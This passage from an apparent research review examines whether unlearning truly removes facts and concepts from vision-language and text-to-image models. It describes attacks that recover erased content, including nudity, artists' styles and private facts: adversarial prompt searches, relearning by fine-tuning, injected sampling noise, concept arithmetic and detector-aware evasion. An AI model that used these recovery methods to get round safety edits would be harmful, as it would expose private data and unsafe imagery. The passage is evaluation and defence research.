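Unlearning lowered accuracy much less on linked questions than on direct ones. Text-only NPO cut accuracy on direct written questions from 85.1% to 49.8%, but on linked questions only from 69.7% to 53.1%. The unlearned model therefore did better on the linked questions, which the original model had answered less accurately. Across all methods and both kinds of input, accuracy on linked questions stayed between 50.7% and 65.2%.

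Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that a model may recover forgotten knowledge through relational reasoning. That is possible, but the answer to a linked question is not the forgotten fact. A model could name the right country because it associates Ines Marten with that country, even if it can't say where she was born. The averages can't show recovery, because that requires individual cases where the model fails the direct question but answers the linked one correctly and states the missing fact while doing so.

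The experiment with invented people gives a reason to doubt that chaining explains most of the correct answers. Wen and colleagues taught Gemma to name people from descriptions and, separately, to give each named person's favourite number. It did both almost perfectly, yet it gave the right number from a description only 11% of the time. With photographs instead of descriptions, it was right 65% of the time. So the model can get from a face to a fact it learned only with a name, but it doesn't combine facts reliably. Qwen3-VL is more capable, however, and may be better at combining them.

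Rewording the question recovered less forgotten knowledge than linking facts did. After text-only NPO, the model answered 55.6% of paraphrased written questions, compared with 49.8% of the original wordings. Replacing the name with a picture recovered far more from this model than rewording the question did.

### Neurons that respond to one kind of input

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, looked inside the models for an explanation, starting from the opposite leak. After earlier methods unlearned invented people using pictures and text together, the models answered poorly when given pictures but could still answer questions about much of the material in text. UNLINK-VL likewise found that multimodal unlearning left more knowledge accessible through written questions than through image questions. Leaks occur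 in both directions, but UNLINK-VL found that the one from text to images is larger.

They compared the activity of individual neurons and suggest that pictures and plain text activate different ones, so that unlearning with one kind of input misses neurons used by the other. Their method, MANU, scores each neuron with four measures. The simplest compares a neuron's average activity on multimodal inputs, $m$, with its average on text, $t$:

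$$\text{score}=\frac{|m-t|}{m+t+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activity of 3 on multimodal inputs and 1 on text scores about 0.5, while one with an average activity of 2 on both scores 0. The other three measures cover how often the neuron is active, how much its activity varies and how strong that activity is overall. For each neuron, MANU adds up the four scores for the people to forget and divides the sum by the same total for the people to keep. It then sets the weights of the neurons with the highest ratios to zero.

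In a test on LLaVA-1.5-7B that targeted 10% of the invented people, pruning 2% of the selected neurons lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them from 49.2% to 38.4%, averaged over both kinds of input. Gradient ascent lowered it only to 43.9% and did more damage to the model's knowledge of the people it was meant to remember. Pruning 10% lowered accuracy on the targeted people further, to 34.8%, but accuracy on the others fell by about as much, from 46.7% in the original model to 34.2%.

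The pruning results support accounting for both text and images when editing a model, but they are weaker evidence that a fact is stored twice. A neuron may respond more to images because it processes faces or layouts, and removing it could disrupt access to a fact stored elsewhere. The first measure also assigns no score to neurons that respond equally to text and images, which is where one would look for a shared copy.

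### Matching, shuffled and blank images

A model's answer to a question about a photograph may not depend on the photograph. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* by replacing the picture with a different one or a blank. They used models that write out their reasoning before answering, and scored how much of the target information appeared in that reasoning.

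VKCR has a narrower aim than the other methods. It is meant to stop a particular picture from leading to private information while the model can still use that information to answer permitted written questions. A correct answer to such a question is therefore a success for VKCR but would be leakage under UNLINK-VL. The table shows leakage scores, in percent, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on invented people.

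| Picture shown | Original model | After VKCR |
|---|---|---|
| The target's picture | 50.28 | 7.39 |
| Someone else's picture (shuffled) | 22.52 | 18.95 |
| Blank picture | 15.52 | 13.19 |

The first column is a useful baseline for checking claims about images. The original model scored 15.52 even with nothing to see, so some of what looks like leakage from a photograph comes from the wording of the question or from guesses. The right picture raised the score by about 35 points, to 50.28. Reporting 50.28 as the amount that the photograph revealed would overstate it by almost half.

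VKCR reduced leakage from the right picture by 85%, but by only about 15% in the other two conditions. Li, Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the edit is specific to the picture. The scores also suggest that the edited model still distinguishes this picture from others and suppresses the facts in response to it. If the model had simply lost the link between the face and the facts, the target's picture should score around 19, like any stranger's, but it scored 7.39, below even the blank. Suppression is all VKCR set out to achieve, and Li, Tan and colleagues say explicitly that they measure behaviour and do not claim to have erased an internal pathway.

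Their tests also show that final answers alone can be misleading. On a second set of invented people, NPO reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 73.1 to 54.5, on a scale where 100 means identical wording. Leakage in the written reasoning fell less, from 98.9 to 86.9. Another method, gradient difference, cut that leakage to 66.6, but the rate of unsupported claims in the reasoning rose from 22.5 to 56.1. Lower leakage is unsatisfactory if the model makes up facts instead, for example by wrongly calling Ines Marten a dentist.

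### Bringing facts back with prompts and extra training

Most of the tests above ask fixed questions. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) introduces UnLOK-VQA, a benchmark that varies both the questions and the images. Human reviewers filtered and verified its 500 samples, each a picture with a question and its answer. Every sample comes with three types of rephrased image and three types of rephrased question, which an unlearned model should also fail to answer. It also has two types of neighbouring image and an average of four neighbouring questions, to check for damage to related knowledge. The paper treats deletion as a contest in which a defence tries to remove a single fact and attacks, with or without access to the model's weights, try to retrieve it.

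*POPS* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the tester, who never sees the forgotten data, train the model. It uses people the model still knows to search for a phrase to add to questions. It then collects the unlearned model's answers to questions with that phrase and fine-tunes the model on those answers and the accompanying pictures.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on invented people. Accuracy is for four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing would score 25%. ROUGE-L measures the overlap in wording between free-form answers and correct ones, from 0 to 1. MultiDelete trains the model to treat a matching picture and text as unrelated, and the strong version does this more aggressively.

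| Unlearning method | Accuracy before POPS (%) | Accuracy after POPS (%) | ROUGE-L before POPS | ROUGE-L after POPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.0 | – | 0.457 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 39.2 | 42.9 | 0.436 | 0.551 |
| MANU | 37.6 | 43.7 | 0.457 | 0.478 |
| MultiDelete | 31.4 | 38.8 | 0.219 | 0.371 |
| MultiDelete, strong | 31.4 | 33.9 | 0.014 | 0.197 |

After unlearning with the strong version of MultiDelete, the model's free-form answers had almost nothing in common with the correct ones. POPS raised the overlap, measured by ROUGE-L, from 0.014 to 0.197, which Li, Zhu and colleagues call a fourteenfold improvement. The new score is still only 43% of the original model's, and accuracy rose by just 2.5 points. Some of the overlap could come from the model writing normal sentences about people again, since both shared phrasing and correct facts raise ROUGE-L.

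In two rows, the model scores higher than the original on both measures. Gradient ascent followed by POPS scored 0.551, compared with 0.457 before any unlearning. Recovery alone can't take a model beyond what it originally knew, so the extra training must also have improved how it answers such questions. By ROUGE-L, the model pruned with MANU had not forgotten anything even before the extra training.

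The paper's headline figure, a recovery of 82%, is a share of a small loss in accuracy. It comes from a separate test of gradient ascent, in which unlearning lowered accuracy from 43.5% to 40.2% and the POPS attack raised it to 42.9%, recovering 2.7 of the 3.3 points lost. When the model had to fill in a missing fact without options to choose from, unlearning lowered accuracy from 25.7% to 14.5%, and POPS raised it only to 18.2%, recovering a third of the loss.

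POPS is only partly an input route, because its second stage changes the unlearned model's weights. Adding the phrase alone, without changing those weights, raised accuracy to 42.5%, and this increase was most of the recovery on that measure. The rest depends on fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether that recovered facts still in the model or taught them again.

Li, Zhu and colleagues argue that pictures are essential to the attack. The full version raised accuracy 3.7 points above the unlearned model's score, whereas removing the pictures from both stages lowered it to 6.1 points below that score. The drop shows that training without pictures did harm and that this procedure failed to reach the facts through text, but it doesn't show that the facts were unreachable that way.

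On UnLOK-VQA, the effect was smaller. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 85.4%, and POPS raised it to 87.1%. Because accuracy had fallen by only 3.8 points, there was little to recover.

### Why refusals transferred when facts did not

One earlier experiment suggests the opposite. Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether unlearning in text alone could make vision-language models safer against harmful requests that include pictures. They trained only the language model, without any images. The training made harmful responses less likely and refusals such as "I cannot assist with this" more likely, while keeping responses to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

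Text-only unlearning on LLaVA-1.5-7B reduced the share of attempts that a safety classifier classified as successful from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set of harmful image-text prompts and from 37.5% to 1.8% on another. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, the rates fell from 54.9% to 2.1% and from 40.7% to 1.6%. Unlearning with images as well as text was less effective, with rates of 28.5% and 21.0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and took up to six times as much computing.

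Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that adding images to the unlearning data brings no benefit. Their comparison can't quite establish that, because the text-only and multimodal versions used different collections of harmful prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on image-text data left the success rate on the first set at 61.1% with one collection, but at 7.9% with a more diverse one, almost as low as text-only unlearning. The variety of the examples may have mattered more than whether they included images.

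Still, the transfer from text to images was real and large, and UNLINK-VL found nothing like it. The difference in goals may explain this. A model that refuses to describe something dangerous may still be able to describe it, and the safety classifier counts the refusal as a success either way. A test of forgetting that scored refusals this way would produce false negatives, missing knowledge the model still had.

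But training a model to refuse isn't enough to make the effect transfer to images. In UNLINK-VL, a model trained on text alone to say it didn't know still answered 72.6% of the image questions. The bigger difference is how much the training examples have in common. Harmful requests share features that a model can recognise whatever the topic, and the responses to avoid also resemble one another. An edit to the language model can make that whole kind of response less likely, and adding a picture to the prompt doesn't change what kind of response it is.

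A single fact has no such general feature. "Glassblower" is a harmless word that the model must still use for other people, so the edit has to suppress it only for Ines Marten. In text-only training, her name is the only sign that a question is about her, and a photograph doesn't contain her name.

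## Does a returned concept prove that the model still knew it?

When a model that was edited to forget churches generates one in a test, the image comes from both the model and the tester's input. The knowledge of churches may have stayed in the weights, the test may have supplied it, or the model may have rebuilt the church from related concepts that the edit did not remove, such as towers and stained glass.

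A returned concept is strong evidence that the model still knew it only if the same test would rarely succeed on a model that never learned the concept. Call the success rate on such models $p_0$, and the success rate on models that kept the concept $p_1$. One success multiplies the odds that the model kept the concept by $p_1/p_0$. Suppose an auditor starts with even odds and $p_1$ is 0.9. If $p_0$ is 0.8, a success raises the probability from 50% to only 53%. If $p_0$ is 0.05, a success raises the probability to 95%. Researchers rarely measure $p_0$, because they would need a model trained without the concept.

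### What each explanation predicts

If the knowledge stayed in the weights, the concept should return even when the input contains no picture of it and nothing optimized to match one. Komaei Koma and colleagues tried ordinary random seeds, which contain neither, so the visual content had to come from the model. A model trained without the concept should not produce it from such seeds.

If the test supplied the concept, the result should vary with the reference material, and the same procedure should also "recover" things that no model was trained on. Learned embeddings might supply the concept, since Weng and colleagues describe them as a way to inject concepts from a few reference images.

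A model's ability to rebuild an erased concept should depend on what else it can draw. For example, if it assembles a horse from donkeys, saddles and racetracks, erasing those as well should make the horse harder to bring back. A model that had learned only those three concepts, and never horses, should also produce a horse in the same test.

| Control | What it means if the control also succeeds | What remains open |
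|---|---|---|
| A network with random weights | The procedure copies its input | Nothing further, since the test is invalid |
| A model trained without the concept | Success doesn't require stored knowledge | Whether the test or related concepts supplied the content |
| A concept that no model has seen | The test can supply a concept | Whether it did so for the erased concept |
| An equal search for an unrelated concept that the model never learned | The search can force out a picture or fool the detector | Whether the erased concept was any easier to find |

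A random network, like the one in *TINA+*, can expose copying but can't rule out help from a trained network's general skill with pictures.

The control with an unseen concept takes the least effort, because a tester can run it on the unlearned model itself. The scrambled church in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* comes close to such a control, but whether it looks like a success depends on the measure. Its CLIP similarity to "church" fell by only 10%, while a classifier's score fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001.

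Some of the earlier evidence, such as RECALL's lower success with a picture of a bird and the unusual activations in the RECORD experiments, has more than one possible explanation.

### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues distinguish between a model that avoids knowledge still in its weights and one whose knowledge has been destroyed. In four kinds of test, they search for inputs that bring the concept back, give the model part of a picture, change the path of generation, and track the replacement images as the edit gets stronger. The tests give the model different amounts of information, which helps distinguish avoidance from destruction.

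The test that changes the path of generation gives the model the least help. It keeps the ordinary prompt and adds extra random noise after each denoising step, so that the half-finished image can leave the path the edit steers it along. Lu and colleagues tried seven noise levels and kept the image with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept. The table compares this test with two searches by the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. The last column shows how well each model still generated unrelated concepts.

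| Model | Learned word vector | UnlearnDiffAtk | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

For ESD-u, random noise recovered the concept almost as often as a word vector fitted to pictures of it. Noise contains no information about churches, so the test can't have supplied the concept. Choosing the best of seven tries explains only part of the result. ESD-u showed the concept in 1.0% of images from plain prompts, and at that rate the best of seven independent tries would show it about 7% of the time.

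Much of the effect didn't need extra noise either. A standard sampler that adds a moderate amount of randomness at each step gave recognition rates of 13.0% for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE, while the usual deterministic sampler gave rates close to zero. An auditor who used only the deterministic sampler would miss leakage that a user could cause by changing a setting.

The results for learned word vectors also provide a partial control. The same kind of search recovered the concept in 71.2% of UCE's images and 0.6% of the gradient-ascent model's, so the fitted vector can't have supplied the whole concept by itself. Relative to each model's score on unrelated concepts, the recovery rates are still 95% and 1%. But as with the half-finished pictures, a model trained against the concept is an imperfect substitute for one that never learned it.

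Lu and colleagues place UCE and both versions of ESD nearer to avoidance, and gradient ascent nearer to destruction, though they say the division isn't absolute. STEREO resisted all three tests in the table, yet it often completed the concept when the original model had generated the first ten steps. In individual cases, extra noise brought a church back from STEREO and gradient-ascent models after both searches had failed.

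They also offer a mathematical argument that noise can bring back an erased concept. They assume that the edited model retains weak signals of the concept, so the argument can't show that those signals exist. They conclude only that the probability of generating the concept is above zero, which would be true of almost any model that adds Gaussian noise at every step.

### How quickly a model relearns

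Further training tests the weights more directly. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used ESD and UCE to unlearn ten kinds of object, then tried to restore them with two fine-tuning procedures. The first reverses ESD's training objective for about 200 updates. The second runs DreamBooth for 500 updates. DreamBooth is a personalisation technique that changes the model's weights to tie a rare word to a small set of pictures. An image classifier gave these average recognition rates, in percent.

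| Unlearned with | Unedited model | After unlearning | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

(The paper's text gives 59.03% for UCE after reversed ESD, but the ten published rates average 48.80%.)

Liu and Zhang restored the concept of a cassette player in about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with reversed ESD, using a single graphics card. The classifier had recognised cassette players in only 6.75% of the unedited model's images, so there was little to restore. Liu and Zhang conclude that both unlearning methods suppress concepts without eliminating them.

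For reversed ESD, that conclusion depends on which model acts as the teacher. The procedure trains the unlearned model towards the target

$$\hat\epsilon_{c^*}+\gamma\,(\hat\epsilon_c-\hat\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

where $c$ is the erased concept, such as a church, $c^*$ is a broader one, such as a building, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. If the ESD model supplied these guesses itself and had met its own training target exactly, the bracket would point away from churches, because ESD reverses that difference. The almost complete recovery therefore suggests that the unedited model supplied them, as does the paper's notation, which gives the teacher and the unlearned model different symbols. In that case, a model that could draw churches taught the unlearned one to draw them again.

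DreamBooth's pictures also supply the concept, and some scores rose well above those of the unedited model. After ESD and then DreamBooth, CLIP similarity to five painters' styles averaged 0.666, compared with 0.219 for the unedited model, so the new training or the measurement must account for much of that score. But golf balls, which still appeared in 68.5% of images after UCE, appeared in only 15.0% after DreamBooth.

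Fast relearning can still be evidence about the weights if there is something to compare it with. Suppose an unlearned model needs $n_u$ updates to reach a given standard and a model that never learned the concept needs $n_0$. The saving is

$$1-\frac{n_u}{n_0}$$

If the unlearned model needs 50 updates to regain the concept and a model that never learned it needs 500, the saving is 90%, and the unlearned model must have kept most of what it needed. If the second model needs only 60, the saving is 17%, and the concept is easy to learn. Liu and Zhang measured only the equivalent of $n_u$, the number of updates the unlearned model needs.

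Even if fine-tuning restored the concept with much less training than a model that never learned it would need, this would not show which inputs can still produce the concept in the unlearned model. Fine-tuning creates a different model, and DreamBooth also links the concept to a word that had no connection to it before. A user who can only enter prompts cannot make either change.

### A model that never saw a painting

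A control model does exist for artistic styles. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a generator called Blank Canvas on about nine million photographs. They removed pictures whose captions mentioned art or whose content resembled it, and checked 10,000 of the remaining images by hand. They found no paintings, but 71 images showed other artwork, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. They also replaced the CLIP text encoder, which learns from pictures, with one trained only on text.

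They then trained a small adapter for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings. The results scored 0.34 for similarity to the artist's work, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. In a study with 42 participants, 76.2% of choices favoured Blank Canvas for style. Blank Canvas also did about as well as Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same kind of adapter, although roughly a third of that model's training data is art.

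An auditor who fine-tuned an unlearned model on twenty Van Goghs and got his style back would therefore have learned very little about whether the model still knew it, because a model that had never seen a painting could have reproduced the style after the same fine-tuning. This comparison concerns the quality of the finished pictures, so it doesn't show whether prior exposure makes learning faster. It also doesn't cover objects.

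Prior exposure did matter in a test without fine-tuning. StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference picture during generation, scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion and 0.22 on Blank Canvas. The gap suggests that tests without fine-tuning are better at distinguishing a model that has learned a style from one that hasn't, though Blank Canvas's much smaller training set may explain some of it.

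### Relearning speed depends on where the edit was

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a relearning test on six models that had unlearned Van Gogh's style. The researchers froze all the models' weights and trained small modules added to the denoiser's attention layers. They trained for 100 updates, each using one picture from a set that the original Stable Diffusion had generated in his style. Afterwards, the style appeared in 81.5% to 98.5% of images for ESD, UCE, SPM and ConceptPrune, and in all images for the paper's own method, CeFlune, but in only 27.5% for AdvUnlearn.

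AdvUnlearn was the slowest of the six models to relearn Van Gogh's style, but its denoiser was never edited and can still generate images in that style. Relearning was slow because the edit is in the text encoder, which the added modules couldn't repair. They had to adapt the denoiser to the edited encoder's vectors instead. Slow relearning therefore doesn't show that a model has thoroughly forgotten a concept.

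Edits to different parts of the denoiser also differ in how easily fine-tuning reverses them. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), golf balls returned to an ESD-u model after fine-tuning on 50 images. Van Gogh's style needed more images to return after ESD-u and didn't return after ESD-x. According to the paper, this is because ordinary fine-tuning updates the weights that ESD-u changed and so can undo the edit directly, whereas ESD-x changed only cross-attention.

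### Training on everything except the concept

A better relearning test keeps the concept out of the new training data. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) ran this test on seven unlearning methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4. After erasing 100 celebrities from each model, they fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities and prompted it with the erased names. In a separate test, they erased automobiles, ships and birds together and fine-tuned on other objects. The table shows recognition rates in percent. SDD and EraseDiff are fine-tuning methods.

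| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

EraseDiff's result for celebrities is hard to explain without stored knowledge. After fine-tuning that didn't show it the erased faces again, the model went from never producing a recognisable target to producing one in 69.3% of images. Learning to draw other people shouldn't teach it what Andrew Garfield looks like. But the text encoder learned from captioned photographs and may hold some information about his appearance. Fine-tuning might have repaired the general link between names and faces and let the denoiser use that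 information. The knowledge would still be in the system's weights, but finding out whether it was in the text encoder or the denoiser would require a control denoiser trained without images of him.

The effect can appear after as few as 20 updates on 250 pictures, as it did in a model from which MACE had erased ten celebrities. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that an erased concept can return when the prompt doesn't mention it. A model asked for an airplane, an object it was supposed to keep, drew an automobile.

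UCE hardly changed in either test, but that doesn't show that it removes more than other methods do. In tests by Lu and colleagues, a learned word vector recovered objects from UCE more often than from any other model. UCE redirects a name's keys and values with an exact calculation, and training on other names does little to reverse that. A concept's return in this kind of test is therefore strong evidence that the weights held it, but failure to return is only weak evidence of removal.

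The paper's theory describes something different from its experiments. It analyses a linear denoiser with weights $W$ and assumes that unlearning was complete, so that $W$ has no component left in the erased concept's directions $\mathcal C$. The gradient of the new training loss $\mathcal L_t$ then still satisfies

$$\lVert P_{\mathcal C}\nabla_W\mathcal L_t\rVert_F\ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

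Here $P_{\mathcal C}$ keeps only the part of the gradient in those directions, $1-\alpha_t$ is the amount of noise, and $\gamma$ measures how much the new training data overlap with the concept. If they overlap, training pushes weight back into the erased directions. Since the starting model held nothing there, the theory describes rebuilding the concept from related data. It may help explain how training on other vehicles could restore automobiles, but it doesn't explain how the model regained one particular face.

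### Rebuilding from concepts that the model kept

A model trained to forget horses may still draw them because it retains related concepts, such as jockeys and racetracks. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that this leakage can't be prevented without damaging other concepts. They recorded cross-attention activations halfway through generation and treated each concept as the region of activations that produces it. A concept's overlap, $\kappa$, is the share of its region that other concepts also occupy.

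Suppose that no prompt produces the erased concept with a probability above $\varepsilon$. The unlearning must then change the activations for other concepts by an average of at least

$$\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $L$ limits how strongly a change in activations can affect the probability of seeing a concept. The result assumes that such a limit exists and that erasure has to move the concept's activations by some minimum distance. With equal $L$ and $\varepsilon$, the minimum damage from erasing dogs ($\kappa=0.89$) is about 3.3 times that from erasing castles ($\kappa=0.27$).

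Their tests of thirteen methods broadly fit this. With STEREO, the concept returned for only 3.5% of indirect prompts, but the score for preserving neighbouring concepts was 18.0, ranging from 1.8 for dogs to 32.0 for castles. SEOT, which changes the encoded prompt during generation, preserved neighbouring concepts much better (85.1), but the erased concept returned for 24.5% of indirect prompts.

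The choice of neighbours weakens the case considerably. The neighbours for dogs include puppies and Labradors, and the neighbours for horses include mares and foals. Mares alone produce an overlap of 0.78 with horses, and adding every other neighbour raises it only to 0.81. But mares are horses, so erasing horses should erase them too, and some of the reported damage is intended. Donkeys are a better test because they are not horses, and STEREO did spoil them in the sample images.

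Petsiuk and Saenko tried combining inputs directly in 2024. In *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, they start from the observation that guidance roughly adds up, so that the effect of "sports car" is close to the effects of "car" and "fast" together. They model an edited response $g(c)$ as a mixture of the replacement $y_0$ and the original response $g^*(c)$:

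$$g(c)=\lambda(c)\,y_0+(1-\lambda(c))\,g^*(c)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is near 1 at the erased name and shrinks as the input moves away from it. A tester can approximate the original model's guidance for the concept by combining several more distant inputs.

The tests covered 15 objects and characters, including zebras and churches, after concept ablation, ESD and UCE. Combined inputs produced more images above every chosen CLIP similarity threshold than ordinary prompts did. Training concept ablation for twice as long weakened the effect but didn't stop it.

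However, the inputs still named the erased object along with other things. The zebra's return therefore shows that the edit had limited reach, which is better evidence that the model still knew the concept than that it rebuilt it from others. A purer test would erase "sports car" and prompt the model with only "car" and "fast". If a sports car appeared, few people would call it a failure of unlearning, because a model that can draw fast cars has to be able to draw something like a sports car.

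Blank Canvas gives limited evidence that a model can rebuild a concept without the concept's name. Ren and colleagues traced some of Blank Canvas's pictures to the training images that had influenced them most. The top five for a picture in Picasso's style were all paintings from the adapter's examples, while those for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein were ordinary photographs. These are single examples, but they suggest that pictures containing no art already have some elements of a style.

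### Whether the system can produce it, and whether the weights hold it

Someone running a public service mainly needs to know how often users can bring the concept back with the inputs available to them, whatever its source.

A painter who wants all trace of her work removed from a model needs to know whether the weights still contain any of it. Testing this requires the controls, because a picture that came from the test itself doesn't show that the developer failed to remove her work.

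What a model knows can differ from what it produces. AdvUnlearn's denoiser still holds Van Gogh's style, even when ordinary prompts to the complete model rarely produce it. Blank Canvas was trained on no paintings, yet it imitated painters convincingly with an adapter. Ren and colleagues conclude from the second case that keeping artists' work out of the training data may not be enough to protect their style.

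## Which repairs close a route, and which only move the leak?

A repair closes a route if inputs using that route no longer bring the concept back, but it only moves the leak if another kind of input still does. Most papers test a repair mainly on the inputs that motivated it, so judging a repair usually requires results from several teams.

### Training against searched prompts

Receler (2024), AdvUnlearn (2024) and STEREO (2025) search for inputs that bring the concept back and train against them. In *SafeRedir*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that uses the unlearned model's weights, against two of these three methods, as well as plain ESD and their own repair. The table shows the attack success rates in percent.

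| Method | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 56.3 | 69.4 | 23.4 |
| Receler | 46.9 | 60.9 | 14.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.7 | 53.1 | 7.8 |
| SafeRedir | 9.4 | 50.2 | 3.1 |

AdvUnlearn's training clearly helped with nudity, but the search still recovered Van Gogh's style from all four in at least half of attempts. Receler did only slightly better than ESD. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) found an even smaller difference with the same attack for nudity, which succeeded 93.2% of the time against Receler and 95.8% against ESD.

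STEREO resisted this attack better in the *TINA+* tests, but inverted noise still brought concepts back from it. Inverted noise also worked against Receler, and RECALL's optimised images worked against AdvUnlearn. Adversarial training made concepts harder to recover through text, but inputs that the training didn't cover could still bring them back.

### Projecting the concept out of cross-attention

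Diversified Unlearning trains on more prompts to cover more wordings. Moon and colleagues' method, CASE, instead bases its edit on the output of each cross-attention layer, recorded while the model generates the concept. They use these outputs because they vary with the half-finished image, the denoising step and the layer, whereas the text vectors that UCE works from stay the same throughout generation.

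For a painter or celebrity, CASE uses six short prompts, ten starting noises per prompt and ten denoising steps. It averages each layer's output over the image, which gives 600 vectors per layer, and finds the main directions that account for 95% of their variation. It does the same for concepts that the model should keep. If $P_F$ projects onto the directions to forget and $P_R$ onto those to retain, the edit is

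$$E=I-P_F(I-P_R),\qquad W_k\leftarrow EW_k,\qquad W_v\leftarrow EW_v$$

The operator $E$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the retained directions and removes the concept's directions from the rest, so vectors entirely within the retained directions don't change.

This protection has a price when the two sets overlap. Suppose the concept has a single direction $f$ of length 1. The formula then gives

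$$Ef=\lVert P_Rf\rVert^2 f$$

If the cosine between $f$ and the retained directions is 0.6, 36% of the concept's signal survives. This is why suppression weakened when Moon and colleagues added more concepts to retain. With no retained concepts, CASE suppressed Pikachu almost completely but also damaged other characters. The edit is also easier to justify for $W_v$ than for $W_k$, because a layer's output is a mixture of values, and keys only determine the proportions.

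Moon and colleagues trained simple classifiers on either layer outputs or text vectors from the six short prompts, then tested them on more varied prompts. With six vectors each, the layer-output classifier recognised 64.3% of prompts for the concept and the text-vector classifier recognised 12.0%. They didn't report how often either classifier wrongly flagged prompts for other concepts. The edit itself provides better evidence, because replacing layer outputs with text vectors raised the share of images that showed the target from 13.9% to 39.2%, while other concepts survived about equally well in both versions.

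The main tests covered ten concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 10,000 prompts for each. The unedited model produced the three target painters' styles in 65.5% of images. CASE lowered this to 20.7% and Receler to 3.3%. But Receler also made other painters' styles less recognisable, from 63.6% of images before editing to 28.7%, while CASE lowered this only to 60.1%.

CASE was rarely the best at forgetting, but it had the best combined score in all four concept categories because it balanced these aims. The combined score is also an odd guide to unlearning, because a model that has forgotten nothing can score higher than an edited one. For painters, the unedited model scored 0.462 and UCE scored 0.329.

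CASE resisted attacks meant to recover nudity far better than most alternatives. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 34.7% of attempts against CASE, compared with 83.1% to 100% against the seven other methods. Attacks on CASE using learned word vectors succeeded in 23.2% of attempts, and those adding extra noise during generation succeeded in 3.3%.

However, these three attacks were tested only on nudity. To remove nudity, CASE used 50 example prompts and no concepts to retain. That is its harshest setting, and the score for preserving nearby concepts fell from 60.9 to 40.2. The only attack tested on painters was Ring-A-Bell, which succeeded in 17.4% of attempts against CASE and 2.5% against Receler.

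CASE also becomes less selective as it erases more concepts. The gap in CLIP similarity between retained and erased styles shrank from 8.9 points with one erased style to 3.3 with a hundred, though it stayed wider than for the four other methods tested. Moon and colleagues extended the edit to Stable Diffusion XL and Flux, but did not test image inputs or inverted noise on any model. Inversion with an empty prompt would be a revealing test, because the text conditioning would contain little of the concept for the edit to remove.

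### Changing the prompt or the latent during generation

SafeRedir leaves the generator's weights alone and adds a separate 50 MB network that runs alongside it. At each denoising step, this network examines the encoded prompt, the latent and the step number. If it detects the forbidden concept, it moves the prompt's token vectors towards a safe version. In "a church at dusk", it should shift "church" towards something like "building" and leave "dusk" almost unchanged. For a token vector $p$, the correction is

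$$\hat p=p+\alpha\,\lVert p\rVert\,\tilde\Delta$$

Here $\tilde\Delta$ is the direction of the shift and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is its strength. A mask reduces the shift for harmless words. The network learns all three from pairs of prompts that differ only in the forbidden concept.

Checking the latent as well as the text helps a detector catch disguised wording. On a set of adversarial prompts, a text-only detector was right at 51.7% of denoising steps, while the full version, which also used the latent, was right at 74.7%. The full version flagged 99.6% of the prompts at least once, which is enough to trigger a correction. But checking at every step also gives a harmless prompt many chances to cause a false alarm.

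Liu and colleagues also tested an attack that used information about the detector to try to evade it. Its success rate for nudity ranged from 1.6% to 7.8%, below the 9.4% of ordinary UnlearnDiffAtk. An attack with more information should do at least as well as one with less, so this one probably used the information poorly, and its low success rate is weak evidence of robustness.

All the attacks on SafeRedir used text. SafeRedir might detect a church in an uploaded picture because it checks the latent, but it can only change the prompt's vectors. That may not be enough if the latent already contains the church's outline.

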